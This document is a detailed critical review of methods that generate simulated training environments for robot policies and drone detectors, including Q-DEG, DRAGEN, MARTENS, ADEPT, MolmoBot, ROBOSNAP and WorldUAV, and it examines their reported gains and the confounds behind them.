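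Q-DEG can train only on environments where the model succeeds in some of its four attempts and fails in others, and these can be hard to find. When Zhao and colleagues drew each number uniformly from its whole valid range, most environments were too difficult. In 3,200 runs, they found an average of 179 usable environments for π0.5, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and none for π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs movements as a sequence of tokens.

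Q-DEG instead starts close to the standard scene and moves outwards. A method called CMA-ES draws eight environments at a time from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts it towards those with the highest scores. The reward for variety comes from the rising threshold t in each cell of similar environments. The threshold starts at zero. An environment with failure rate p scores p − t, and the threshold then becomes

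0.9t + 0.1 × max(p, t).

Suppose the search keeps finding environments in one cell where the model fails three times out of four. The first scores 0.75 and raises the cell's threshold to 0.075. After ten of them the threshold is about 0.49, so the eleventh scores only 0.26, less than the 0.5 for an environment in an empty cell where the model fails half the time. If the search stops finding improvements, it restarts from the hardest environment in a random occupied cell.

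Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with two simpler generators. One, which they call randomization, draws environments from fixed normal distributions around the standard settings. The other uses CMA-ES to look for failures without rewarding variety. Each generator had 3,200 runs to find environments, and its data was then used for 10,000 steps of fine-tuning.

### Results for three models

The researchers held back 20% of each generator's environments for testing. They tested every model on all three held-out sets and on the ten standard tasks of the Spatial suite. The table gives success rates, with the source of the fine-tuning data at the top of each column.

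| Model | Test | Before | Randomization | CMA-ES | Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | Standard tasks | 96.8% | 68.6% | 82.6% | 89.6% |
| | Randomization | 29.2% | 39.4% | 37.8% | 48.7% |
| | CMA-ES | 27.9% | 38.5% | 24.8% | 29.8% |
| | Q-DEG | 54.8% | 51.3% | 36.9% | 56.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Standard tasks | 96.2% | 94.8% | 86.7% | 93.8% |
| | Randomization | 56.3% | 82.3% | 68.8% | 78.1% |
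| | CMA-ES | 45.8% | 52.5% | 48.3% | 75.8% |
| | Q-DEG | 47.2% | 50.8% | 55.6% | 69.1% |
| π0.5 | Standard tasks | 98.4% | 85.6% | 93.6% | 95.6% |
| | Randomization | 77.4% | 78.0% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| | CMA-ES | 55.0% | 49.4% | 69.2% | 58.0% |
| | Q-DEG | 38.0% | 61.8% | 70.5% | 81.8% |

The headline result is π0.5's gain of 43.8 points on Q-DEG's own test. The same model gained 10.7 and 3.0 points on the other two hard tests.

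Training π0.5 on other data also produced much of the 43.8-point gain on Q-DEG's test. The model trained on randomization gained 23.8 points, and the one trained on CMA-ES gained 32.4. Zhao and colleagues report in an appendix that a π0.5 model trained on the uniformly drawn environments scored 71.7%, a gain of 33.6 points. Sampling without any search therefore achieved about three quarters of the Q-DEG model's gain. The uniform-sampling model did slightly better than the Q-DEG model on the CMA-ES test (60.2% against 58.0%), but worse on the randomization test. For the two weaker models, uniform sampling found so few usable environments that the researchers didn't try fine-tuning on them.

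π0.5 is also the model for which the choice of test matters most. Averaged over all three models, Q-DEG's data raised success by 22.3 points on its own test and 14.5 on the other two. Most of that improvement carries over to environments from another generator, which is good evidence of a coverage gain within this simulator.

### The own-generator advantage

The table allows a direct calculation of H, the own-generator advantage. For π0.5 with CMA-ES and Q-DEG, it is

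½ [(69.2 − 58.0) + (81.8 − 70.5)] ≈ 11.3 points.

Each model beat the other by about 11 points on the test from its own generator. The next table gives H for every pair of generators, calculated from the unrounded scores.

| Pair of generators | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES and Q-DEG | +7.1 | −7.0 | +11.3 |
| Randomization and Q-DEG | −2.2 | +11.3 | +4.9 |
| Randomization and CMA-ES | −6.0 | +4.6 | +7.2 |

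A negative value means that the models did relatively better on the other generator's test. With OpenVLA-OFT, the Q-DEG model beat the CMA-ES model by 13.5 points on the Q-DEG test and by 27.5 points on the CMA-ES test. Fit to Q-DEG's environments can't explain a lead that is about twice as large on the CMA-ES test.

One possible explanation is that CMA-ES produced environments too similar to one another for the model to learn much from them, even about other environments from the same search. Zhao and colleagues observed that its environments tended to cluster around a few arrangements. The CMA-ES version of OpenVLA-OFT improved by only 2.5 points on its own test, and the CMA-ES version of π0-FAST got worse on its own. Chance in fine-tuning could also explain the result, because the table reports only one set of scores for each combination of model and generator.

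The 7.1-point advantage for π0-FAST mostly reflects harm done by the CMA-ES data. Q-DEG's data raised the model's score on Q-DEG's own test by just 1.3 points, while CMA-ES data lowered it by 17.9.

H averages 3.5 points over all nine comparisons, which is small next to the gains of 20 points or more elsewhere in the table, but the individual values vary too much for a precise estimate. H also leaves out whatever the three generators share, which is nearly everything: the simulator, the 25 parameters, the ten tasks and the repair step that keeps objects in sensible places. Zhao and colleagues didn't test their models on LIBERO-PRO or LIBERO-Plus, whose designers chose the changes independently.

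### Weaknesses in the comparison

All three hard tests consist of environments in which the original model failed at least once, so a retrained model can gain there just by failing in different environments. The original π0.5 failed at least one of its four runs in each environment during the search, so it succeeded at most 75% of the time. When the researchers ran it again on the environments from randomization, it succeeded 77.4% of the time, so some of these environments evidently seemed hard only because of bad luck. That luck doesn't inflate the reported gains, because the table uses the second set of runs, but a retrained model can still gain by failing in different environments.

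The comparison also lacks a model fine-tuned for another 10,000 steps on the original demonstrations, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from additional training and from how the tests were selected.

The test environments were chosen at random from the same search as the training environments, so some may be near-duplicates of them. If near-duplicates alone were enough to raise scores, the CMA-ES models should have gained the most on their own tests, because their environments were the most clustered. But two of the three barely improved or got worse, so near-duplicates are probably not the main reason for the gains.

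*Many Ways to Succeed* (2026) divides LIBERO-Plus more strictly. It keeps certain settings out of the training data and reserves whole kinds of change for testing, including changes to camera position, lighting and the arm's starting pose. Q-DEG could be tested similarly by training on environments with moved objects and testing on ones with moved cameras.

The generators probably also supplied different amounts of training data. Zhao and colleagues don't state the amounts, but their reported percentages allow a rough estimate. With OpenVLA-OFT, all four scores on randomization's test correspond to whole numbers of successes in 96 runs, or 24 environments with four runs each. For the tests from Q-DEG and CMA-ES, the smallest run counts that match the scores are 392 and 636, or 98 and 159 environments. If each test is a fifth of what its generator found, randomization supplied about a quarter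 as many environments as Q-DEG, and CMA-ES supplied about 60% more than Q-DEG. Extra data may therefore partly explain Q-DEG's lead over randomization, but probably not its lead over CMA-ES.

### Losses on the standard tasks

Every kind of fine-tuning made the models worse on their original tasks. Zhao and colleagues describe the losses as slight, but π0-FAST fell from 96.8% to 68.6% when fine-tuned on data from randomization. Fine-tuning with Q-DEG did less damage, lowering π0-FAST by 7.2 points, π0.5 by 2.8 and OpenVLA-OFT by 2.4.

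Whether the gains outweigh these losses depends on how often the robot meets hard environments. The researchers summarize each model by averaging the four tests equally, which gives hard environments three quarters of the weight. For a robot that works mostly in standard scenes, the balance is different:

| Model trained on Q-DEG data | Average gain on the three hard tests | Loss on standard tasks | Share of hard environments needed to break even |
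|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 24.6 points | 2.4 points | 9% |
| π0.5 | 19.2 points | 2.8 points | 13% |
| π0-FAST | 7.6 points | 7.2 points | 49% |

Q-DEG is therefore a good choice for the first two models even if only one environment in seven is hard. For π0-FAST, it is a good choice only if about half the environments are hard. This calculation assumes that the hard environments in use resemble an equal mixture of the three tests.

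### The test on a real arm

Zhao and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a Kinova JACO arm in two tasks, reaching for a bowl in the centre of the table and reaching for a bowl next to a plate. They built simulated copies of both tasks and fine-tuned the model on 40 simulated demonstrations of each. They then gave each generator 832 simulated runs to find hard environments, and trained the model for another 10,000 steps on the successful runs.

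This time the researchers trained the baseline for another 10,000 steps too, using the original demonstrations, so extra training alone can't explain an improvement over it. The test also took place outside the simulator, where merely adapting to rendered images would help a model little. The researchers alternated between models during testing to limit the effect of changes in the room.

They report that the Q-DEG model outperformed the baseline and the models trained on the other generators' data. The gripper's final positions suggest why. In the plate task, the baseline often moved to an empty area to the upper right of the bowl, and the CMA-ES model often stopped to the lower right. The Q-DEG model reached the bowl more consistently. The other models' errors resemble the memorized positions that Zhou and colleagues found with LIBERO-PRO, so training on Q-DEG's data seems to have made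 π0.5 rely more on the bowl's actual position.

The arm only had to place its gripper around the rim of the correct bowl within three minutes, so the test measures whether the model can find an object but gives little evidence of whether it can lift or place one. Each model had 20 trials per task. A model that succeeds in 10 of 20 could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 30% to 70%, so only large differences between models are convincing.

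## Generated objects, scenes and terrain tested on real hardware

Q-DEG's 25 numbers can change a bowl's position but not its shape. DRAGEN (2021) generates new objects for a robot arm to grasp, and ADEPT (2025) generates terrain for off-road robots. MARTENS (2024) only rearranges boxes and lighting, but it tested the retrained models on photographs of the real workplace. All three projects reported better results outside the simulator. Targeting explains these gains only if the same amount of untargeted simulated data would have helped less.

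### DRAGEN: harder objects within a set distance of the data

In an extreme example of a failure that is useless for training, from Google Research's *PAIRED* (2021), an adversary arranged walls so that the agent could not reach its goal. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (Ren and Majumdar, 2022) avoids such failures by limiting how much the generated environments can differ from a set of realistic ones.

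They measure how far one collection is from another with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average change needed to turn one into the other. Suppose a dataset contains four mugs whose handles leave gaps of 3, 4, 5 and 6 centimetres for the gripper. If every gap narrows by half a centimetre, the new collection is 0.5 centimetres from the original. The distance is the same if the smallest gap narrows from 3 centimetres to 1 and the others don't change, because 2 centimetres averaged over four mugs is also 0.5. All the collections within a chosen distance of the original form a Wasserstein ball.

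DRAGEN looks for the policy π that does best against the worst collection in the ball:

min over π of max over P with W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ of E_P[C(π, e)].

Here P₀ is the original dataset, P is an altered dataset, W is the distance between them and ρ is the limit on that distance. C measures how badly the policy performs in environment e, and is high when the robot fails. The limit applies to the dataset as a whole, so the search can concentrate most of the allowed change on the few mugs where a small change raises C the most.

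Changing a mug's surface point by point would mostly produce broken shapes. DRAGEN therefore works with a learned model of the objects:

1. A generative model learns to describe each object in the dataset by a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and to turn such a list back into an object.
2. Training also shapes these variables so that they predict the policy's cost. Differences that affect grasping then show up in the numbers.
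3. The program changes an object's numbers in small steps, each in the direction that raises the cost fastest, while the distance limit holds it back.
4. The policy trains on the resulting objects, and the search starts again against the improved policy.

If the deployment distribution lies inside the ball, the policy's average cost in deployment can't exceed the maximum in the formula. An ordinary search for failures provides no such bound. In practice the bound is a goal rather than a guarantee, because small steps may miss the worst collection and the costs come from a simulator. The ball is also centred on the developers' own data, so a model trained only on mugs can produce awkward mugs but is unlikely to produce scissors.

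Ren and Majumdar found that policies trained with DRAGEN generalized well in simulation to conditions outside the training distribution, both in grasping and in swinging up a pendulum using camera images. On a real arm, the DRAGEN grasping policy transferred better than one trained with domain randomization.

Comparing DRAGEN with domain randomization is useful because domain randomization doesn't target objects the policy handles poorly. But the two methods also get their objects from different sources, so DRAGEN's lead could come from its search for difficult objects or from a learned model that produces more realistic ones. Training a third policy on random objects from the same learned model would separate the two explanations.

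### MARTENS: box detectors on two packing lines

*In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators* (Humeniuk, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2024) describes MARTENS, which searches for failures in two industrial systems. In each system, a robot arm moves three cardboard boxes from a conveyor to a pallet. One arm has a suction gripper and the other has a two-fingered gripper. The YOLOv8 detector finds the centre and angle of each box in a camera image.

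The researchers trained a detector for each system on 1,200 images from Isaac Sim, with random box positions and lighting. They then used a genetic algorithm to look for failures. It described each scene with ten numbers: two coordinates and an angle for each box, and the brightness of the light. It scored each scene by the detector's largest errors in position and angle, then combined and altered the highest-scoring scenes to make new ones. The simulated arm attempted the whole task in every scene, which took about five minutes of computing.

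In five runs of 220 tests each, the search found 794 failures with the suction gripper, compared with 532 for random testing. This is the upper end of the reported 25% to 50% increase. The lower end comes from the two-fingered gripper, where the search found 34 failures and random testing found 27. A difference of seven could easily be chance, but the search also found many more near-failures (112 against 33), in which the arm succeeded despite an inaccurate detection.

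When Humeniuk and colleagues fine-tuned the detectors on these failures and near-failures and replayed the same scenes, the arms succeeded in 983 of 986. This is weak evidence about new scenes, because the detectors had just trained on images of the old ones. Arms using detectors fine-tuned on the results of random testing did about as well when the scenes from that testing were replayed, succeeding in 616 of 617.

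The test on real images is more informative. The researchers labelled about 100 photographs for each system, taken in the production environments that the simulated scenes copy. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a detector finds more of the boxes and outlines them more closely.

| Training data | Suction gripper | Two-fingered gripper |
|---|---|---|
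| Random simulated images | 0.911 | 0.723 |
| Random simulated images, then failures from the search | 0.915 | 0.822 |
| Real images only | 0.806 | 0.755 |
| Random simulated images, then real images | 0.936 | 0.871 |
| Random simulated images, then failures, then real images | 0.948 | 0.892 |

The second row has the headline scores of 0.91 for the suction gripper and 0.82 for the two-fingered gripper. The detector had already reached 0.911 for the suction gripper with random images, so adding the failures improved that score by almost nothing. Adding them raised the two-fingered gripper's score by about 0.10.

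The researchers did not use the same photographs to test a detector trained on equally many random scenes. They had fine-tuned detectors on the results of random testing, but they tested those only in the simulator. Those detectors would not have provided an equal comparison either, because random testing supplied 59 scenes for the two-fingered gripper and the search supplied 147. The gain of 0.10 could therefore come from the choice of scenes, the larger number of scenes or the additional training.

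A difference in box angles is another possible explanation. Boxes in the original training images were turned by up to 25 degrees, but the tests allowed up to 30. If a program draws three angles at random from the wider range, at least one will fall outside the narrower range 42% of the time. Some of the new training scenes therefore contained angles that the original images lacked, but random images drawn from the wider range would have supplied them too. The angles can't be the full explanation, because the detector for the two-fingered gripper rarely failed despite them.

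The last three rows of the table show the effect of adding a little real data. Humeniuk and colleagues used 60% of the photographs for training and 20% for testing, so each score is based on about 20 images. Detectors trained first on simulated images clearly did better than those trained on real images alone. But detectors that had also trained on the failures scored only 0.012 and 0.021 higher than those that hadn't. With so few test images, that difference is too small to attribute to targeting. The fine-tuning was brief, with 6 passes through the real images for one system and 12 for the other.

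All the photographs came from the workplaces that the simulator imitates, so the scores are weak evidence of how the detectors would do on another packing line. The researchers left tests with the real robot to future work. Engineers at Sycodal, the company that took part in the study, blamed the remaining errors with the smaller boxes on distortion from the real camera's lens. Searching over box positions and brightness can't reveal that problem, because the simulated camera doesn't have that distortion.

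### ADEPT: terrain that keeps pace with the robot's skill

ADEPT looks for terrain of medium difficulty instead of the worst cases. In *ADEPT* (Yu, Xu and Liu, 2025), a wheeled robot learns by reinforcement learning to reach a goal across rough ground, while a generator keeps adding new ground to its training set. The generator is a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in steps. It makes a new terrain as follows:

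1. The program measures the robot's success rate s on a sample of existing terrains.
2. It gives each terrain a weight of exp(−(s − s̄)²/σ²), where s̄ is the desired success rate and σ sets how quickly the weight falls on either side.
3. It adds noise to the terrain maps and averages them according to their weights.
4. The diffusion model removes the noise from the average, which leaves a new terrain.

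With a desired success rate of 70% and σ = 0.2, a terrain has a weight of 1 if the robot crosses it 70% of the time, 0.37 if it crosses it 90% of the time, and 0.02 if it crosses it 30% of the time. More noise in step 3 makes the new terrain less like the terrains it came from, so the program adds more when the training set has little variety.

The method works only if blending terrains also blends their difficulty. Yu, Xu and Liu (2024), in *Adaptive Diffusion Terrain Generator for Autonomous Uneven Terrain Navigation*, tested this on an earlier version of ADEPT. They generated 480 terrains, and the success rates on most of them were close to the weighted average of the rates on the original terrains. ADEPT adds plants, longer stretches of connected ground and a more realistic simulation of the depth camera's errors to that version.

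To find out which parts of the method matter, the researchers trained versions without the diffusion model, without the curriculum that matches terrain to skill, or without both. They tested some of these versions in Gazebo, a simulator not used for training, with 1,000 pairs of start and goal points on each of 30 terrains.

| Source of terrain | Matched to skill? | Success in Gazebo |
|---|---|---|
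| Diffusion model | Yes | 87% |
| Fixed set of 3,000 real terrains | Yes | 67% |
| Hand-designed formulas for slopes, waves and obstacles | Yes | 43% |
| Diffusion model | No | Not tested |
| Fixed set of 3,000 real terrains | No | Not tested |
| Hand-designed formulas for slopes, waves and obstacles | No | Not tested |

All three versions with Gazebo scores match terrain to skill, so the leads of 20 and 44 points reflect where the terrain came from and are good evidence that the diffusion model helped. They don't show whether this targeting helped, because the researchers left out the versions without a curriculum after those did badly in an earlier test.

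That earlier test does isolate the effect of targeting, because it compares two policies trained with the same set-up on terrain from the same diffusion model, one with the curriculum and one without. The policy with the curriculum earned higher rewards on held-out terrain, over 60,000 pairs of start and goal points. But both were teacher policies with an exact map of the ground, not the student policy that controls the real robot using noisy sensor data.

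In the 2024 study, the 100 maps for evaluation also came from the same patch of southern California as the 3,000 maps for training the diffusion model. The published coordinates enclose about 0.38 square kilometres, which has room for roughly 2,300 separate maps of 12.8 by 12.8 metres, so some of the 3,100 maps must overlap unless the coordinates are imprecise. The shared location can't easily explain the benefit of the curriculum, since both policies learned from the same diffusion model, but it may have given the diffusion model an advantage over the hand-designed formulas.

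The Gazebo terrains avoid this problem because they copy ground in Idaho, more than 1,000 kilometres away. But the results on them probably come from the older system, since every figure in ADEPT's table matches the 2024 table after rounding. The advantage over hand-designed terrain also fell from 44 points to 17 with a larger vehicle that copes better with rough ground. With that vehicle, the 2024 version succeeded in 85% of runs and the hand-designed version in 68%.

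### Field trials with wheels and legs

Yu and colleagues tested the 2024 version outdoors at nine sites, including forest, mud, gravel and dunes, with 36 pairs of start and goal points at each. The published percentages correspond to 222 successes in 324 runs. The best of four rival navigation methods, a conventional planner, succeeded in 190. This lead shows that the whole system worked well, but not how much the generated terrain contributed, because the rival planner didn't learn from simulated terrain. The researchers didn't publish results for the policies trained on real or hand-designed terrain, saying only that those policies had limited success.

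The robot also did worse outdoors when its training left out part of the ordinary randomization. It succeeded in 204 runs without random variation in friction, mass and other physical properties, and in 208 without random sensor errors. Those totals are 18 and 14 below the full system's, differences small enough that chance could account for much of them. Both versions still beat the planner.

In the only physical comparison between terrain generators in this work, a four-legged robot walked a 1.2-kilometre loop through the same sites, only once with each controller. It fell twice with the policy trained on diffusion terrain, 6 times with the manufacturer's controller, and 11 times with the policy trained on hand-designed terrain, often because it jumped suddenly. Both learned policies had again trained with a curriculum. Yu and colleagues suspect that the hand-designed terrain was unrealistic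 and too hard, which would make the realism of the terrain the important difference.

Yu and colleagues tested ADEPT in three outdoor trials of about 1.3 kilometres each, giving the wheeled robot one distant goal per trial. A person had to intervene once, for a sharp turn at a road crossing. No other policy drove these routes, because the rival methods usually need a new waypoint every few metres. The trials show that a policy trained only in simulation can cover long distances on real ground. Neither study describes using maps of its field sites to build the generator, so a close match to those sites probably does not explain the success.

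ADEPT provides evidence that targeting helped in simulation, but not that it helped outdoors. DRAGEN provides the strongest evidence that targeting helped on hardware, because its baseline on the real arm was trained on untargeted data, though part of the gain may come from its learned model of objects. MARTENS can't separate the effect of targeting from that of more images and more training.

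## Large simulated training sets tested on real robots and real images

Developers can also train robots on a wide variety of simulated rooms, cameras and objects without first searching for failures. The best evidence for this approach comes from tests on real robots and real photographs.

Domain randomization succeeded in early tests on real robots. The network that Tobin and colleagues trained on flat colours and checkerboards located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, and a robot using it picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. The network did much worse when trained with fewer than about 1,000 random textures. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), from OpenAI, then automated the choice of how widely to vary the simulation. Its method, automatic domain randomization, starts from a single environment and widens the range of a parameter, such as the size of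 the cube, whenever the policy does well at the edge of the current range. After training only in simulation, the policy got a real robot hand to complete the moves for a moderately scrambled cube 60% of the time and for the hardest scrambles 20% of the time.

### MolmoBot: 1.7 million simulated demonstrations

Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) has since tried the same idea on a much larger scale. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes and 130,000 objects. A rule-based program laid out about half of the scenes as houses, and a language model helped design most of the others, which include museums and cat cafés. The extra variety came with less reliable physics. Doors, drawers and other moving parts passed a motion test 99% of the time in the hand-built rooms but only 65% of the time in the scenes designed with the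 language model.

*MolmoB0T* (2026) describes the robot policies that Ai2 trained on such scenes. The training set has 1.7 million demonstrations from about 94,000 scenes, with more than 11,000 objects to handle. For each demonstration, a program randomizes the lighting, textures, friction, object positions and camera positions. A scripted planner with access to the exact position of every object then performs the task. In the main model, the researchers froze the part that processes images so it couldn't adapt to the quirks of rendered pictures.

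They tested five policies on a real arm in four rooms at two institutions. Each policy had 30 attempts per room at tasks such as putting a banana in a bowl. Two of the policies, π0 and π0.5, had trained on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data and were then fine-tuned on DROID, a set of real demonstrations recorded with the same kind of arm. The other three had never trained on real robot data.

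| Policy | Robot data | Kitchen | Workroom | Bedroom | Office | All rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | Simulated | 70% | 90% | 87% | 70% | 79.2% |
| MolmoBot, current image only | Simulated | 87% | 77% | 67% | 60% | 72.5% |
| MolmoBot-Pi0 | Simulated | 53% | 60% | 23% | 50% | 46.7% |
| π0.5 | Real | 63% | 27% | 10% | 57% | 39.2% |
| π0 | Real | 20% | 3% | 0% | 13% | 9.2% |

MolmoBot-Pi0 has the same architecture as π0, so comparing the two comes closest to isolating the effect of the data. MolmoBot-Pi0 succeeded in 56 of 120 attempts and π0 in 11. This is strong evidence that simulated data alone can prepare a robot for real rooms. The choice of model also mattered, since the current-image version of MolmoBot, trained on the same data, succeeded in 31 more attempts than MolmoBot-Pi0.

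Much of MolmoBot's lead over π0.5 probably comes from its varied cameras. The DROID demonstrations mostly show the scene from over the robot's left or right shoulder, while MolmoBot's simulated cameras could be placed anywhere around the workspace. MolmoBot had 48 more successes than π0.5, but only two of those came from the kitchen, where the researchers used a shoulder camera. The other rooms also had different objects and surfaces (the bedroom task took place on a bed), so the camera may not account for the whole difference. Still, a robot that works wherever someone puts the camera has gained useful coverage.

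The comparison also favours MolmoBot because its simulated data for this arm consists entirely of picking up and placing objects, the same task used in the test. DROID covers 86 tasks, and the models from Physical Intelligence have to divide their capacity among many skills. Some of MolmoBot's lead may therefore come from specialization. That would still benefit a developer who needs a robot for picking and placing, but the lead doesn't show that simulated data is better in general.

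In a small test, a mobile robot grasped door handles less reliably on types of door that were rarer in its training data. It grasped the handle in all three attempts at a door of a common type, but in only one of six attempts across two doors with handles on the right, which were rarer.

### Which kinds of variety helped

The most direct evidence on coverage comes from MolmoBot experiments that varied one property of the training set at a time. The researchers trained the current-image version of the model only to pick up objects, then tested it in simulation and on the real arm.

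- **Number of demonstrations:** Success rose as they went from 10,000 to 25,000 and 50,000 demonstrations from the same 5,000 scenes. The improvement was clearest on the real arm.
- **Number of object classes:** Going from 10 to 100 classes helped in simulation, but the benefit on the real arm soon levelled off.
- **Number of scenes:** More scenes made little difference, with the number of demonstrations fixed at 50,000.

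These results only partly support the claim that variety closes the gap between simulation and reality. According to The Decoder's *Ai2 releases new robotics models trained entirely in simulation*, Ranjay Krishna, who directs the Ai2 team responsible, attributes the smaller gap to more varied environments, objects and camera conditions. But adding environments or object classes beyond a fairly low number didn't clearly improve real-world performance, and the researchers didn't vary the range of camera positions in these experiments.

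However, more demonstrations also mean more variety, because each has its own lighting, object positions and camera view. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the larger sets supplied more distinct examples rather than more training. The useful variety may come mostly from how the arm, object and camera are arranged, and less from the surrounding room. The researchers suggest something similar, and add that the model's earlier training on ordinary images may already have taught it to cope with different backgrounds.

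Each real-arm result comes from only 30 attempts, too few to rule out a moderate benefit from more scenes. Each simulated scene also has several rooms, so even the smallest training set contained many backgrounds.

MolmoBot's robustness doesn't extend to every new setting. The researchers rebuilt ten tasks from LIBERO with their own arm and cameras, and the current-image version succeeded in 8% of attempts. Without the surrounding clutter, it succeeded in 37%, ranging from 78% for a chocolate pudding to 2% for butter. The π0.5 policy did worse, at 1% with clutter and 2% without. On a task from another benchmark, every policy failed when told to "put spoon on towel", but some attempts succeeded after the researchers added the word "the" before each noun. Even training on extremely varied simulated layouts can leave a policy sensitive to small changes in wording.

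### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

A less ambitious approach is to train on simulated and real demonstrations together. In *HyperSim* (2026), the combined training error is

L = α L_sim + (1 − α) L_real,

where L_sim and L_real are the average errors on the two kinds of data and α is the chance that a training example comes from the simulator. If α is 1, the policy trains only on simulated data, as MolmoBot does. If it is 0, the policy trains only on real data.

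In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested mixtures of simulated and real training data on a robot arm and a humanoid. Adding simulated data improved performance on real tasks by an average of 38%, even when it differed noticeably from the real data.

*Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (Wei, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) studied a single task in more detail: pushing an object across a surface using camera images. It tested more than 40 policies in over 800 real trials. Simulated data helped most when real data was scarce, and adding more of it improved performance until the gains levelled off. Adding real data raised the performance at which they levelled off, so the two kinds of data weren't interchangeable.

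In one of their results, policies did better when simulated images looked somewhat different from real ones, which seems to contradict the usual aim of making simulated images realistic. The best policies had learned to tell the two apart. A likely reason is that the same push moves an object differently in the simulator and on a real table, and a visible difference helps the policy identify which one it is in and adjust. If so, the physical mismatch is a more serious problem for pushing than the visual one. A closer visual match can still help with other tasks.

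### Rebuilding the room where the test takes place

*ROBOSNAP* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) matches its simulated data to one room at a time. It turns a single photograph into a simulated scene. It reconstructs the table and the objects on it as solid shapes, then moves them slightly until they rest stably under gravity. The background becomes a separate layer that looks right from new camera positions but can't be touched.

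They tested ten tasks in four real settings, including closing a laptop and putting a spoon in a pot. For each task, they recorded 30 real demonstrations and generated 4,000 simulated ones in the reconstructed scene. They fine-tuned π0.5 and π0 on different mixtures of this data, using the same number of training steps, and ran every policy 30 times per task in the real settings.

| Share of real training examples | π0.5 | π0 |
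|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32.7% | 29.3% |
| 60% | 41.7% | 42.7% |
| 20% | 35.7% | 31.0% |
| 0% | 17.3% | 15.0% |

The 60% mixture did best for both models. There were so few real demonstrations that reaching that share meant using each one about 200 times as often as each simulated one. The gains of 9 and 13 points correspond to 27 and 40 extra successes in 300 attempts, which chance would not easily produce and extra training can't explain.

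Zhang and colleagues also changed the real settings in six ways and retested π0.5.

| Change to the real setting | Real data only | 60% real, 40% simulated | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 41.7% | 9.0 points |
| Camera moved | 13.3% | 31.7% | 18.4 points |
| Arm started from another pose | 5.7% | 23.3% | 17.6 points |
| Object moved 10 cm | 16.7% | 33.0% | 16.3 points |
| Room light turned off | 26.3% | 37.3% | 11.0 points |
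| Extra objects on the table | 29.0% | 39.0% | 10.0 points |
| Table covered with a cloth | 25.7% | 35.0% | 9.3 points |

They report that these changes lowered success by an average of 13 percentage points with real data only and 8 with the mixture. Relative to each policy's normal score, the average loss was 41% with real data only and 20% with the mixture. The mixture helped most when the camera, arm or object was moved. New lighting, extra objects and the cloth did less harm even with real data only, and the mixture's gains there were about the same as in the unchanged setting.

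Part of this improvement comes from better coverage. Thirty demonstrations recorded in one arrangement provide little information about how to reach an object from another starting pose, and the simulated data supplied enough of it to help on a real arm. The LIBERO-Plus data, which contained no new starting poses, barely improved robustness to them.

But the training data resembles the test unusually closely. Half of the simulated demonstrations contain the same six kinds of change as the test, in equal numbers, and all of them take place in a copy of the test room. Zhang and colleagues didn't withhold any kind of change from training to test whether the policy could handle it, and they report no tests in a different room.

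Their test without the reconstructed background gives a rough idea of how much matching the room contributes. On two tasks, the full mixture raised π0.5's success from 36.7% to 50.0% and from 50.0% to 80.0%. Without that background, it reached 43.3% and 66.7%. Roughly half of the gain therefore depended on showing the right room, although the differences are only two and four attempts out of 30. A rival method that alters the backgrounds of real demonstrations reached 36.7% and 53.3%, so the benefit didn't come from changing the images alone.

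That match is useful for a robot that will stay in one room. The reconstructed scenes can also serve as a test, since success rates in them correlate with real ones.

### Generated drones in real footage

Learned generators can also add objects to real recordings instead of building whole scenes. *WorldUAV* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a video world model to insert small drones into stock footage of fields, streets and coastlines. A language model planned each flight path, and the path supplied the labels for the drone's position. The resulting set has 205,778 images for training and testing drone detectors.

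They compared it with SynDroneVision, a set of game-engine images, and DUT, a set of real photographs. The table gives the mean average precision of one detector, YOLOv12l, on three sets of real test images.

| Training data | DUT test | UAV-Eagle | Drone Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUT (real) | 0.937 | 0.773 | 0.493 |
| SynDroneVision | 0.736 | 0.785 | 0.428 |
| WorldUAV | 0.784 | 0.795 | 0.468 |
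| DUT and SynDroneVision | 0.951 | 0.812 | 0.505 |
| DUT and WorldUAV | 0.957 | 0.837 | 0.523 |

Most of the advantage of training on DUT's real images rather than WorldUAV's generated ones was specific to DUT. The detector trained on DUT leads the one trained on WorldUAV by 0.153 on DUT's own test (the first column), but by only 0.025 on Drone Dataset, and it trails by 0.022 on UAV-Eagle. The first column alone is therefore weak evidence that real training images are far better than generated ones.

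Adding WorldUAV to the real images raised the score by 0.020 on the DUT test, 0.064 on UAV-Eagle and 0.030 on Drone Dataset. The gains were larger on the last two tests, where a closer fit to DUT alone should have produced smaller ones. The detector had more room to improve on those tests, so the sizes are hard to compare, but this is still good evidence of better coverage. UAV-Eagle is an especially useful test because its type of drone isn't among the 12 in WorldUAV.

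WorldUAV also has about 45% more training images than SynDroneVision, which could explain its lead in the table. Liu and colleagues checked this by cutting it to the same size and adding each set to DUT. They did so for two other detectors, and only on the DUT test:

| Training data | YOLOv8l | YOLOv9e |
|---|---|---|
| DUT only | 0.896 | 0.915 |
| DUT and SynDroneVision | 0.944 | 0.955 |
| DUT and an equal-sized part of WorldUAV | 0.950 | 0.963 |
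| DUT and all of WorldUAV | 0.957 | 0.966 |

Most of the improvement came from the game-engine images. The more realistic images added 0.006 and 0.008, and reduced the share of drones the detectors missed by 1.6 percentage points in both cases. For YOLOv9e, they also raised the share of false detections from 0.9% to 1.9%. It's unclear whether WorldUAV's larger leads on the other two datasets would remain under the same control.

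None of these gains required searching for failures. WorldUAV does nearly the opposite, keeping only frames in which an existing detector finds the drone close to its planned position.

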